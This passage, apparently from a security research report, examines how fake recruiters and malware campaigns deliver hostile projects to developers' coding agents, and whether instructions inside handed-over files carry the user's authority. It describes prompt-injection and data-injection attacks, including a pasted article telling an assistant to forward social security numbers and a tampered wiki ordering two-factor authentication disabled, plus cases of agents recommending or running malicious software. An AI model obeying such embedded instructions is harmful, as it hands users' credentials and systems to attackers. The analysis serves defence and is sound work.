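The result shows that the attack is possible, but the two reports don't give the number of attempts or the success rate. It also doesn't show that delegation is more dangerous than working by hand. The researchers say the agent followed what looked like legitimate installation steps. A developer who followed the same steps might well have lost control of the computer too, although a careful one would at least have had a chance to stop and check them.

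### Campaigns that agents run into by themselves

Attackers have already published material for agents to find. *Никаких эксплойтов, только README* (Antipov, 2026) describes the SolanaCry case, which the security company AIR Security reported on 29 October 2026. The attackers put a fake starter kit for the Solana blockchain on GitHub. An agent asked to build a Solana application may look for a template, and AIR Security found the fake kit at the top of the search results, with 286 stars. Its setup instructions lead the agent to install a genuine remote-support program, which the attackers had configured to let them control the computer without the owner seeing it. Developers who let their agents choose components and run commands may never see the installation step.

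In SolanaCry, the agent found the kit by itself, so nobody had to persuade the developer to use it. The delegation pathway requires deceiving the user, which didn't happen here. SolanaCry is closer to the case of the web agent that runs into a hostile pop-up.

The reported harm is also limited. AIR Security presented no confirmed thefts, and Antipov names no developer whose agent installed the program. The download had disappeared by the time AIR Security's researchers examined the attack, so they had to recover it from a web archive. They linked the program's settings to attackers who had earlier used a similar installer in fake material about a trading platform. The attackers seem to have reused an old method against agents.

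A much larger operation, FakeGit, made a similar change after years of targeting developers with copied projects and lookalike accounts. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a July report by Island, which makes a browser for businesses, counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects in the operation. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons for AI agents, in a wave that peaked in April 2026, and public catalogues of such add-ons contained over 600 listings for these projects. Anyone who followed the installation instructions got a program that steals passwords and active login sessions.

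Island also counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the projects. One person or automated system can download a file many times and never open it, so this figure doesn't show how many people were victims.

Island asked three AI products for particular kinds of add-on without giving them any links. Gemini put a malicious project first. ChatGPT included the same project among three options and called it the best place to start. Claude Code recommended a harmless add-on but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attackers' installation instructions. In other runs, Claude Code looked at the malicious project more closely and refused to recommend it.

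In these tests, the agent found the material and passed it to the user, who would then have had to install it. In the candidate's case, the user passes the material to the agent. An attacker who deceives the agent into recommending something also benefits from the user's existing trust in the agent, whereas a fake recruiter has to earn the candidate's trust.

Techzine describes another test of FakeGit, in which Claude Code downloaded a malicious project to a test computer, noticed suspicious signs, and stopped before running the malware. Many developers would presumably have run it, so delegation may have lowered the risk here. Island's researchers stressed that this one test doesn't show how reliably coding agents detect such attacks.

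### Two campaigns closer to the recruiters

In a newer campaign, the developers chose the malicious material themselves. Faisal (2026), in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*, reports that attackers used 487 GitHub projects to distribute fake versions of popular add-ons for coding agents, advertised as improved editions. AIR Security exposed the campaign on 26 November. The add-ons worked as described but also installed a program that steals credentials, and three security scanners did not flag them.

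TrojanPony is closer to the delegation pathway than SolanaCry is, because the attackers deceived developers about what the add-ons were and the developers then added them to their agents. It may still fall outside that pathway, since the harmful program could start when the developer installed the add-on, before the agent did anything with it.

The security company ReversingLabs ties the other campaign, which it calls PromptMink, to Famous Chollima. The Hacker News (2026) noted in April that this group is also behind the fake interviews known as Contagious Interview. ReversingLabs found a malicious software package that a coding agent had added to a cryptocurrency trading project. The change is dated 28 February 2026 and lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The package gave attackers access to users' wallets.

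This is the strongest sign that the group's malware has reached software through coding agents, but neither account mentions a recruiter. The co-author credit indicates that the model helped write the change, but the model may have picked the package itself or someone may have asked for it by name. If that person was working for the attackers, they were just using the agent as a tool.

### Have recruiters started targeting agents?

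Nobody has independently documented a recruiter campaign aimed at AI agents. Mitiga's account would be an example of a single attack if it is accurate, and Mitiga doesn't attribute it to any known group. The cases differ both in how good the evidence is and in whether an attacker persuaded a person:

| Case | Evidence | How the material reached the agent or user |
|---|---|---|
| SolanaCry | Observed in use, with no confirmed thefts | The agent found it by searching |
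| FakeGit | Observed in use; Island tested the agents' part | The AI products found it by searching and passed it to the user |
| TrojanPony | Observed in use | Attackers deceived developers, who installed it |
| PromptMink | Observed in use, with the agent's role unclear | An agent added it, but who chose it is unknown |
| Mitiga's interview project | Claimed incident, unconfirmed | A fake recruiter persuaded the developer |
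| 0DIN's project | Demonstration | Researchers supplied it |
| The tasks of Li and colleagues | Experiment on people | Researchers compromised the agents |
| A candidate giving a known campaign's project to an agent | Inference | A fake recruiter persuades the candidate |

The inference in the last row is fairly safe. The known campaigns have infected tens of thousands of devices and mainly target developers, many of whom now use coding agents. Some candidates have almost certainly asked an agent to start one of these projects. The attackers wouldn't have needed to plan for this or even know about it.

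The published investigations would probably not reveal cases in which an agent started the malicious program. Investigators who examine an infected computer or an attacker's server can see that a program ran and what it stole, but the published counts don't distinguish programs that people started from those that agents started. Victims may not think to mention an agent, so investigators could learn a lot by asking them whether they used one.

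Projects that recruiters had written specifically for agents should be easier to find, because their files would contain the instructions. Trend Micro and others have examined many of the recruiters' projects and describe ordinary malicious code. This is modest evidence that recruiters were not yet writing for agents on a large scale when those researchers looked, mostly in the spring of 2026. The evidence may be out of date, because coding agents have become more capable since then, and SolanaCry and TrojanPony both became known in the autumn.

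## What a user can and cannot vouch for

When a candidate asks a coding agent to get a recruiter's project working, the agent usually doesn't know how the project reached the candidate. It could ask, but whether that would help depends on what the candidate can vouch for, meaning what they have good grounds to say rather than merely believe.

### Four separate claims

A user who says "I know where this came from" could be making any of four claims:

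1. I know who sent it.
2. I know who made it.
3. Nobody has altered it since.
4. It is harmless.

None of these claims implies the next, though it's easy to go from the first straight to the last. A user who knows the sender may not know who made the file, as when a colleague forwards a stranger's document. Knowing the maker doesn't rule out tampering. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that attackers who target popular software packages seldom change the source code directly. More often they use stolen credentials to publish a malicious version, so the package people download can be harmful even when the source code is fine. An unaltered file may also have been made to do harm. The fake recruiter's project probably reaches the candidate exactly as the attacker wrote it, so it would pass any check for tampering.

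The user cares about harmlessness, and the other three claims are useful mainly as evidence for it. Whether a file is harmless also depends on how it is used. A template containing text aimed at AI agents may do no harm for years while only people read it, then harm the first person who gives it to an agent. A user who truthfully says "we've always used this template" therefore hasn't established that it is safe to give to an agent.

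Most files from strangers are presumably harmless, so being unable to vouch for one is not a sign that it's hostile. But the user can't tell which ones are harmless.

### Profiles, badges and company names

Candidates often judge a recruiter by their LinkedIn profile. LinkedIn reports that it stopped 99.5% of the fake accounts it detected in the first half of 2025 before any member reported them. PPC Land's *Gen Z loses money to job scams* points out that this is a share of detected accounts, so it excludes any fake accounts LinkedIn missed.

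The remaining 0.5% amounts to roughly 400,000 fake accounts that members reported before LinkedIn caught them. That estimate is based on a total of 83.4 million for those six months, from Fraud Blocker, a fraud-prevention company that compiles LinkedIn's figures. Most fake accounts never contact anyone, since LinkedIn blocked about three-quarters of the 2024 total at registration. Neither these figures nor the newest ones can be used to work out how many fake recruiters are active today. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to its EU disclosures, but this could reflect more fakery or better detection.

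Profiles have long been easy to invent. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) examined a flood of fake profiles claiming to belong to the security chiefs of Chevron, ExxonMobil and other large companies. LinkedIn now offers verification badges, which are better evidence. Axios' *LinkedIn starts verifying recruiters to stop scams* (2024) reports that when the badges were introduced for recruiters, a recruiter could qualify with a work email at a verified company or through an identity-checking partner. Help Net Security's *LinkedIn job scams push most pros to verify roles before applying* reports that members who add a recruiter's job title must now verify their workplace.

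*LinkedIn's profile verification push is accelerating*, by aggregoctt, cites a LinkedIn executive who said that about 60% of verified members had confirmed a workplace and about 27% a government identity document. A typical badge therefore shows that someone once had access to a company email account or something similar. A stranger falsely using a large company's name would have trouble getting one. But the badge doesn't show who is using the account now, and the recruiters' malware steals login details from people with genuine accounts.

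A company's name is weaker evidence than a badge, because anyone can use the name. *How to compromise your system with a job interview* (theaitch, August 2026) describes how someone on LinkedIn offered the writer's friend well-paid, part-time remote work and, after a few messages, sent a coding test that contained a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The company named in the offer knew nothing about it and later published a warning. In hindsight, there were several warning signs: the company's LinkedIn page did not list the recruiter as an employee, the email came from a free Gmail address, and nobody had called the friend before sending the test.

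Such impersonation seems common. In a LinkedIn survey of 8,512 professionals in five countries, 36% of the recruiters said someone had impersonated them. According to PPC Land, 57% of the professionals said they check a job by searching online for the employer or the role, 47% look for the vacancy on the employer's careers site, and around 30% look for a verification badge. The online search is the most common check but the least useful against impersonation, because the company really exists. The careers site is better evidence because the company controls it, but an attacker can copy a real vacancy from it, so finding the vacancy there doesn't show that this recruiter works for the company.

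### Hosting sites, stars and recommendations

Being hosted on a well-known site is very little evidence that a project is safe. It shows only that some account uploaded the project and that the site hasn't removed it. Island counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects from a single operation.

Popularity counts have a similar weakness. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious project that looked like a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were suspected to be fake. Genuine stars are only slightly better evidence that a project is safe. They show that people liked the project, perhaps in an earlier version, but few of those people are likely to have read the code.

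A colleague's recommendation is much better evidence, because the colleague is a real person with something to lose by being wrong. But it usually shows only that the software worked for the colleague and nothing bad seemed to happen. The fake recruiters' programs steal in the background, so a victim could sincerely recommend one. The colleague may also have used a different version of the software.

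Shared contacts on a social network can look like a recommendation, but they may mean only that those people accepted a connection request. Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS cybersecurity college, advises people to assume that they and some of their contacts have already connected with a few fake profiles.

### Signatures and build records

A digital signature is the result of a calculation that only the holder of a secret key can perform. Anyone can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A signature is therefore very good evidence that nobody has altered the file since someone signed it. It is weaker evidence of who made the file, because it shows only that the signer had the key, and Microsoft saw the fake recruiters looking for signing keys, among other things.

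Programmers usually download a package that an automated system has built from source code, and a build record describes how it was built. On npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, the record shows where the package was built, which version of the source code was used, and an entry in a public log, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. Elsewhere, npm warns that a record "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code".

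An attack on 11 May 2026 showed why the warning is necessary. Attackers published 84 malicious packages with valid build records under the name of TanStack, a genuine software project. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a standard for such records, explains that the attackers got their own code into TanStack's automated release process and used its credentials to publish. The records were not forged. They correctly named the project and the release process, and nobody could have told them from the records on legitimate packages.

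SLSA points out that the build system did not meet the standard's stricter level, which requires builds to be isolated from one another and would have prevented this attack. Even the stricter level covers only whether the system faithfully turned the source code into a package, not whether the code was written with good intentions.

Build records still stop some attacks. An impostor who publishes a package under a similar name can't produce a record that links it to the real project. SLSA also suggests that independent parties rebuild packages on their own machines, since a package poisoned during the build would differ from a clean copy. These checks don't protect the candidate much, because a fake recruiter could publish a package with a record that accurately links it to the attacker's own source code, and an independent rebuild would match the package.

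The blog Adventures in Nodeland describes another case, in which OpenAI's build system automatically downloaded the latest version of a package it depended on. The package came from the right publisher and had valid provenance, but it was malicious.

### When the agent gets a false label

A fake recruiter lies to a person about where something came from. An attacker can also mislead the agent about its origin, even if the user and every service involved are honest.

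*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* uses the term "agent data injection" for an attack in which an outsider writes text that the model mistakes for reliable data. When an agent reads an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the agent can normally rely on it. Anyone could have written the body, so the agent shouldn't rely on that. But the model receives both as one run of text and has to work out which is which.

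In one demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. Specifying the maintainer is a sensible precaution, because anyone can comment there. The attacker posts a comment, and the agent wrongly attributes part of it to the maintainer and runs the attacker's program on the developer's computer. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another demonstration, the developer asks the agent to review a stranger's change to a project and accept it if it's sound. The attacker makes it appear that the agent has already reviewed the code and found it harmless, so the agent accepts the change without reading it.

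Across six models, attacks of this kind succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests with one common data format and 33.3% to 100% with web pages. Defences against ordinary prompt injection did not reliably stop them. Against the best of these defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but injected data succeeded up to 50%. Most of the defences try to keep outside instructions from changing the agent's task, but in these attacks the agent continues the user's task using false information.

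The coding agents asked the developer for permission before running anything, but they justified the request with the maintainer's supposed advice, so the developer would be relying on the same false label. A user may then vouch that "the maintainer recommended it" when their only evidence is what the agent told them. A developer who checked the stranger's change outside the agent could have discovered the attack, although, according to the paper, this defeats the purpose of having the agent do the review.

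Some systems enforce labels of origin so that outsiders can't imitate them. That would address attacks that use forged labels, but the candidate's project doesn't need one. The candidate put the project in the folder, so an accurate label would show that it came from the user. A better rule would depend on whether someone can vouch for the content. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to web pages, treating anything the page's owner cannot vouch for as untrusted, regardless of origin.

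### The candidate, the client and the colleague

The candidate can say which LinkedIn account and email address the project came from, but not who was using them. They have only the recruiter's word for who made the project, and they can't tell whether anyone has altered it, because they have no original to compare it with. They may have looked through some of the code, but that isn't enough to show that the project is harmless, and the one theaitch describes had about 180 files. The accurate answer to nearly all of these questions is "I don't know". A candidate who believes the recruiter would more likely say, "It's the coding test from the company I'm interviewing with", and think that was a sufficient answer.

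Suppose an accountant receives a spreadsheet of expenses from a client of several years and asks an agent to sort it and draft some emails. The accountant was expecting the file, and it arrived from the usual address as part of an existing conversation. The accountant has good reason to believe the client sent it, though an attacker could have taken over the client's email.

Who made the spreadsheet is less clear. The client may have typed in some of the amounts, exported others from accounting software, and copied the descriptions from suppliers' invoices. The client could vouch for the amounts but not for the wording of the descriptions, some of which came from people the client has never met. The accountant can check the totals against bank statements, but this wouldn't reveal added text. An odd sentence in a description would only puzzle the accountant, but an agent might act on it. So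 the accountant can vouch for the sender and most of the numbers, but can't say the whole file is harmless for an agent to read.

The third file comes from the normal account of a colleague the user has worked with for ten years. The user can vouch for this colleague's honesty and skill better than for almost anyone else's. But if the colleague's computer is infected, an attacker might have sent the file, or secretly altered it before the colleague sent it.

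These possibilities need different checks. Phoning the colleague and asking "Did you send me this?" would expose an attacker who had taken over the account. To find an alteration, the user would have to ask about the latest changes, as with an infected software project. Even then, the colleague might have built the file from someone else's hostile material.

Ullrich advises checking directly with a coworker who sends an odd request. This is good advice, but an attacker who has read the coworker's messages can send a request that seems ordinary.

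### What an agent could usefully ask

"Do you trust this?" would be a poor question, because the recruiter has already persuaded the candidate to say yes. It also invites the candidate to judge all four claims at once. Questions about what actually happened are more useful:

- How did you get this, and who contacted whom first?
- Had you dealt with the sender before?
- What address did they write from, and have you spoken to them?
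- Have you confirmed it with anyone, using contact details you found yourself?
- Do you need me to run this, or only to explain it?

A deceived candidate will sincerely report wrong conclusions, but is more reliable about what they have observed. If an agent had asked theaitch's friend these questions, the true answers would have been that a stranger got in touch on LinkedIn, wrote from a Gmail address and sent a test without ever calling. The friend didn't recognize this as a scam, but an agent that knew about fake recruiters might well have.

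This works less well against careful attackers. The group that Hutchins studied had company websites, fictitious staff and matching email addresses, and sometimes waited for candidates to apply. A candidate could answer most of the questions accurately and make the job sound normal.

The best reply to the objection is that the user should verify the material through a channel the sender did not supply. The candidate should look up the company's contact details independently, rather than use the phone number in the recruiter's email or the link in their message, and ask whether this person works there and whether the company sent this test. Attackers try hard to control the channel. In LinkedIn's data from January 2026, 90% of reported scam messages included an attempt to move the conversation to private messaging, and over half of those attempts came in the first message.

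An independent check would probably have exposed the impersonation that theaitch describes. But if the attackers invented the whole company, the candidate's own search could lead back to them. The candidate would then need confirmation from someone outside the company, such as a former employee or a customer they already know, and even a real start-up might have few of either. A successful check also establishes only who sent the project, and perhaps who made it. A real company with an infected computer could truthfully confirm that it had sent a hostile test.

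The check also has drawbacks. A large company may take days to reply, and its front desk may not know which outside recruiters it uses. The candidate may fear seeming difficult, though asking is fairly normal now. According to PPC Land, 49% of recruiters in the LinkedIn survey said job seekers had contacted them to check whether a role was genuine. If those job seekers asked the same recruiter who had approached them, they learned very little. Honest start-ups and freelance recruiters would suffer most from a strict rule, because they are the hardest to confirm.

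The FBI received 24,688 reports of job scams of all kinds in 2025, with losses of nearly $363 million, or about $14,700 per report. A few days' delay is minor for a candidate who would otherwise lose that much, but most candidates are dealing with a real employer and would be delayed for no benefit. If the agent asked about every file, people would soon answer without thinking. It seems sensible for the agent to ask only when the material comes from someone the user barely knows and the task involves running it or acting on it.

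Confirming who sent the material is easiest when the user already knows the sender. The accountant can call the client on a number saved years ago, and the colleague may be in the next room. The candidate needs the check most, but for them it is slow and may never give a clear answer. A candidate who can't complete it can still vouch for that fact by telling the agent, "I haven't been able to confirm who this is from." The agent could then read the project without running it or suggest running it in a disposable environment.

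## Whether handing material over gives its instructions authority

Most software projects come with instructions, such as a setup guide that explains how to get the program running. A project instruction file may give coding agents further directions. In the candidate's case, the attacker wrote both, and the candidate has said only that they want the project working. The agent has to decide which of these instructions to follow.

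A source has authority over an agent if the agent should follow its instructions. The recruiter has no authority over the candidate's agent, but the candidate does, and may have given some of it to the recruiter's files by handing them over. If so, the agent would be right to follow the instructions in those files.

### The argument for borrowed authority

The argument that handing over a project gives its instructions authority has three premises:

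1. The user may direct the agent.
2. By handing over a project for a task, the user asks the agent to follow the project's setup instructions.
3. When someone who may direct the agent asks it to follow a set of instructions, those instructions carry that person's authority.

If all three are true, the agent should treat the setup instructions as if the user had typed them. People often treat instructions they are handed this way. An employee whose manager hands over the manual for a new printer and says "set this up" follows the manual without checking each step with the manager.

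Users may direct their agents, but they can't give them more authority than they have themselves. Suppose the candidate opens the project on a work laptop. They have no right to give their employer's passwords to a stranger, so instructions in the files they hand over can't authorize the agent to do it. This limit protects much less on the candidate's own computer, because nearly everything there is theirs to give away.

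Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. A user who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what is in it, including any instructions, but hasn't asked the agent to carry them out. The accountant who wants a client's expenses sorted has no use for instructions in the spreadsheet. In Mitiga's account of a fake interview project, the developer asked how to run the project, and an explanation would have been enough.

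The premise is much more plausible if the candidate says "get this working", since people normally do that by following the setup guide. Even then, the candidate is asking for a result, and the steps matter only as a means to it. A step that doesn't help get the project working falls outside the request, even if it appears in the middle of the guide.

### Authorising instructions that nobody has read

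The third premise is the most doubtful, because the candidate has probably not read the instructions, and it may seem odd that someone could authorise a step they don't know about.

People often authorise steps they haven't read. A homeowner who asks a plumber to install a boiler according to the manufacturer's manual has authorised the steps in the manual without opening it. If authorising a step required reading it first, delegation would save much less work, because a user who had to study the whole setup guide might as well follow it themselves.

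This kind of permission has limits. If one page of the manual told the plumber to post the house keys to an unfamiliar address, the homeowner's request wouldn't justify doing so. The homeowner authorised the manual as, roughly, "the steps for installing this boiler", and that page doesn't fit the description. Similarly, in many countries a signature usually binds people to ordinary contract terms they didn't read, but courts may refuse to enforce a term that nobody would have expected.

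A user could still mean to authorise everything in a document. Someone who wrote a long list of steps last week might tell the agent to do all of them without asking questions. That is reasonable for the user's own list, but a candidate has little reason to give a stranger such broad permission, so the agent shouldn't assume that "get this working" includes it.

Even if the candidate read the instructions, they might approve a harmful step, because a step that downloads an attacker's program can look like any other download. They would reject it if they knew what it did, so the permission that matters is the one they would give if they understood its effects.

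The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that setup instructions carry the user's authority if the user would expect them for the task and would accept them knowing the consequences. The agent can often judge from the text whether the user would expect them. Whether the user would accept them depends on what the program does, which the agent can't determine by reasoning about authority.

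Whether the setup guide has authority hardly matters if the project is an ordinary harmful program, because the candidate has directly asked the agent to start it.

### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI (2025) has published rules on this subject in its Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by where they come from:

1. **Root:** fixed rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override.
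2. **System:** further rules from OpenAI, which can vary between products.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever built the application around the model.
4. **User:** requests from the person using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context can override.
6. **No authority:** the model's own earlier messages, the output of tools, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text.

The model should collect every instruction that might apply and give each one the rank of its source. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, has been replaced by a later one of the same rank, or looks like a mistake.

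Quoted text, images, attached files and tool outputs start in the lowest rank, with no authority, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information. This includes the recruiter's setup guide, since an agent reads a project's files through its tools. The guide can gain authority only if a person who has authority delegates it.

The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec already included this default. Mowshowitz quoted it with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and summarised the ranking at the time, which put tools last, below users. By October 2025, OpenAI had put tool output in a rank with no authority.

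A person can give instructions authority for some purposes and not others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer gives the model a customer's quoted preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences include requests to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. OpenAI considers a reply correct only if it refuses free shipping and includes the thank-you.

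Users can lend authority without saying so. When a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to act in line with the project's instruction files and relevant comments in the code. This is close to the second premise of the argument above, but OpenAI attaches conditions. The agent should sort the instructions it finds in four ways:

- It should ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task.
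- It should follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk.
- It should ask about those that the user might have intended but that could have serious side effects.
- In other cases, it should act on its best guess and prominently tell the user what it assumed.

OpenAI adds that when it is unclear where instructions came from, the agent should lean towards asking for confirmation before it does anything potentially harmful. The user may, for example, have pasted in text without reading it carefully, or sent the agent to a web page that an attacker has altered since the user last checked it.

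Under these rules, a user can authorise instructions they haven't read, but the permission gets weaker as the possible harm grows. That fits the boiler example fairly well. The rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says its models don't yet fully do so. A later section covers how well agents recognise hostile instructions in practice.

### What changed in October 2026

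OpenAI released a newer edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the new edition reorganises the guidance around values such as faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

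The new edition also treats manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. The older edition treated following malicious instructions on a website as one example of a model pursuing the wrong goal. The new division is better because the older one grouped an outsider's trick with a simple misunderstanding of the user.

One change since the 2025 edition could matter to a deceived user. The rule that a model should control its side effects has moved from root level, where users couldn't override it, to user level, where they can do so explicitly. A candidate who trusted the recruiter could tell the agent to stop being careful about side effects, and that instruction would have authority. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

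Both editions tell the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the situation looks like a test or simulation. This is useful for take-home projects, which are tests that the agent runs on a real computer.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new example about an agent that pays invoices automatically. If the bank details on an invoice have changed, the agent should ask before paying. The user has given a standing permission to pay invoices, but probably wasn't thinking of a supplier whose account changes. This agent can detect the change because it has the old details. The candidate's agent has no earlier version of the project to compare against, so it can't tell whether anything has changed.

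### The pasted article and the altered wiki

OpenAI illustrates its rule about unclear provenance with two cases in the October 2025 edition. In the first, a user wants an email summarising an article of productivity tips for colleagues, and pastes the article directly into the request. The article ends with instructions for the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward any it finds to an outside address.

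OpenAI asks the model to work out where the pasted article begins and ends and to treat it as a quotation, even though the user didn't put it in quotation marks. Otherwise, the instruction in the article's last lines would count as part of the user's own message and have the user's authority. OpenAI considers treating the article as a quotation especially important if the user might not have noticed the instruction or if obeying it would do something irreversible.

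In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant drafts the summary and then mentions the instruction it found. It asks whether the user wants the instruction followed or whether it came in with the copied text, and promises not to send anything unless the user asks again. Mentioning the instruction is better than silently ignoring it, even though it has nothing to do with the summary, because the user learns that the article is hostile before sending it to the whole team.

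In the second case, a user says the IT department has updated its procedures on the company's internal wiki, and asks the assistant to follow the instructions on that page for the team's accounts. An attacker has altered the page. Most of it is ordinary security advice, but it also includes directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access.

The wiki case is a harder test of the argument for borrowed authority because all three premises seem to hold. The user explicitly asked the assistant to follow the page, the page comes from a source the user normally has good reason to trust, and the malicious directions concern the accounts the user mentioned. In OpenAI's model answer, the assistant still stops, points out that these directions contradict normal security practice, says that someone may have tampered with the page, and asks the user to confirm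 the directions before it changes anything.

So OpenAI doesn't accept that an explicit request to follow a document covers everything in it. This seems right, for the same reason that the plumber shouldn't post the keys. The user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions because they expected that to improve their security.

The question at the end of the model answer is weaker than the rest. The assistant asks whether the user wants it to follow these specific instructions. A user who believes the IT department wrote the page may assume there is a good reason for the instructions and say yes. Suggesting that the user call the IT department would be more useful, because the department knows what it wrote.

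Both cases are also fairly easy, because hardly anyone wants to email social security numbers to a stranger and few IT departments ask staff to turn off two-factor authentication. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier 2025 edition, objects that OpenAI's examples often come from the "most convenient world", where several considerations point to the same answer. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about many of the examples added in the 2026 edition.

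A harder example might be an instruction that fits the task, looks normal and does harm that the text doesn't reveal, as in the fake recruiter's setup guide. The instruction in the pasted article is suspicious because it is irrelevant to the task, and the one on the wiki page because it is obviously dangerous. A setup step that installs one more component for a program shows neither sign.

### The candidate's folder

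OpenAI advises that a project instruction file in the current folder is "likely more trustworthy" than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and that the agent shouldn't trust a random web page at all.

This makes sense for most work. Programmers or their colleagues probably wrote the files in the folder where they work every day, or at least had a chance to object to them. A file's location roughly indicates how much the user knows about it and controls it.

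The file's position is an unreliable sign in the candidate's case, because it shows only that the file came with the rest of the project. The recruiter supplied the entire folder, including the instruction file, and the candidate opened it because the task required them to. An agent that applied this part of the rule by itself would give a stranger's directions too much weight, as it would with any project a user had just downloaded.

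OpenAI says only "likely", however, and it names other considerations for the agent to weigh. Most of them favour caution here:

| Consideration | In the candidate's case |
|---|---|
| How much the user knows about the instructions and controls them | The candidate wrote none of them and may have read very few |
| What the user's request allows | Installing what the project needs and starting it |
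| Whether the instruction fits the request | Setup steps fit, but reading saved passwords doesn't |
| Whether the provenance is clear | Someone the candidate has never met supplied everything |
| Possible side effects | A hostile program could take whatever the candidate can reach |
| Where the agent is working | The candidate's personal computer, unless they have set up a disposable environment |

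Together, these suggest the agent should read the project freely and follow its harmless conventions, such as code formatting. If it finds an instruction to collect passwords, it should ignore it and tell the candidate. It should ask where the project came from before installing or starting anything on the candidate's own computer. OpenAI also says an agent should behave differently in a disposable environment than on a personal computer, so the agent could reasonably ask fewer questions when the candidate uses a disposable environment.

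The agent can do this only if it realises that the project is new to the candidate, which it may have to infer. A coding agent can often see a project's history of changes, and if the candidate's name appears nowhere in it, the candidate probably didn't write the project. The task may also read like an interview exercise. These clues are easy to check, but they don't show that anything is wrong, since honest employers' tests look the same.

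Other parts of the 2025 edition discourage frequent questions. OpenAI tells models to assume that users are reasonable people with good intentions and to avoid trivial questions. It also warns that users who are asked for confirmation too often may start agreeing automatically. An agent that asked about every step of every setup guide would go against this guidance. One question at the start is a reasonable compromise, because the project's origin is the same for every step.

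If the agent explains the danger and asks whether to continue, and the candidate replies that they trust the company and want to go ahead, OpenAI's rules seem to give the agent little reason to refuse, unless it has found something in the project that looks hostile. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely object but respects the user's final decision. The candidate has the authority to decide here, and most of the possible damage would be to their own property.

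This is a serious limitation with no obvious remedy. Most candidates who say this are right, so an agent that overruled them would mostly be refusing to help honest people with tests from honest employers.

### How Anthropic's constitution differs

Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude new constitution*, lists three "principals" that Claude should help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. These roughly match the system, developer and user ranks in OpenAI's order.

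Whoever wrote a document that a user shares is not one of the three principals. Under this scheme, instructions in the document would seem to have no authority of their own, and Claude's reason for acting on them would have to come from what a principal wants. In the candidate's case, this gives the same result as OpenAI's default. The recruiter isn't a principal, so Claude has a reason to follow the setup guide only because the candidate wants the project to run.

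The two companies differ more in how a model should get from there to a decision. OpenAI provides a ranking and a set of cases to sort instructions into. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments", though it also lists a few things Claude should never do. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules the company might have written. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks OpenAI's latest edition has, if anything, widened the difference.

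The candidate's folder shows why a company might prefer judgement to a fixed rule. A rule that favours files in the current folder gives the wrong result when a stranger supplied the folder, and a model that interprets the rule by its purpose could detect the error. OpenAI also leaves room for judgement, so the other considerations can correct the error.

Outsiders can test whether an agent follows a rule more easily than whether it has weighed everything sensibly. For example, a tester can give an agent a project of unclear origin and see whether it asks before doing something risky. A good cover story also works by misleading judgement. A recruiter who can persuade an experienced developer that a project is normal may well have written documentation that persuades a model. A firm rule to ask before running a stranger's software would protect better against such documentation.

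In practice, neither company's products treat every instruction in a project as just information. They could hardly do so, because programmers write project instruction files for agents to follow.

### Four ways to treat embedded instructions

There are at least four general positions on what an agent should do with instructions it finds in handed-over material. They are easiest to compare using an ordinary setup guide, such as one that tells the reader to install a programming language, download the libraries a program uses, create a settings file for a test database, and start the program.

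#### Never follow them

An agent could refuse to take directions from anyone except its user. Attackers would then gain nothing by writing instructions for agents. The agent also wouldn't have to judge whether an instruction was relevant or safe, which is a judgement attackers try to influence.

One objection is that a setup guide consists of instructions, so an agent that never followed any would be of little use for setting up software. Supporters can reply that the agent may still learn from the guide that the program needs a certain library, and then decide for itself to install it because the user wants the program to run.

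Treating the guide as information gives some protection, because the agent has to find its own reason for each step, and it would have no reason to read the user's saved passwords. But if the guide gives a plausible false reason for a harmful step, the agent will still take it. The attacks that misled coding agents with false data show that information can do as much damage as instructions.

#### Follow those that serve the task

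The agent could instead follow only the instructions that help with what the user asked for. Most users probably want this. It gets the project running with the least fuss, and it rules out both the request for social security numbers in the pasted article and the theft that Mitiga describes.

The fake recruiter chose the task, and an attacker who chooses the task can make a harmful step part of it. In 0DIN's demonstration, the agent followed installation steps that looked legitimate in order to do exactly what the developer had asked. Checking whether an instruction is relevant to the task works well against instructions that an outsider has added to someone else's material, but poorly when the same person wrote both the material and the assignment.

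#### Ask the user

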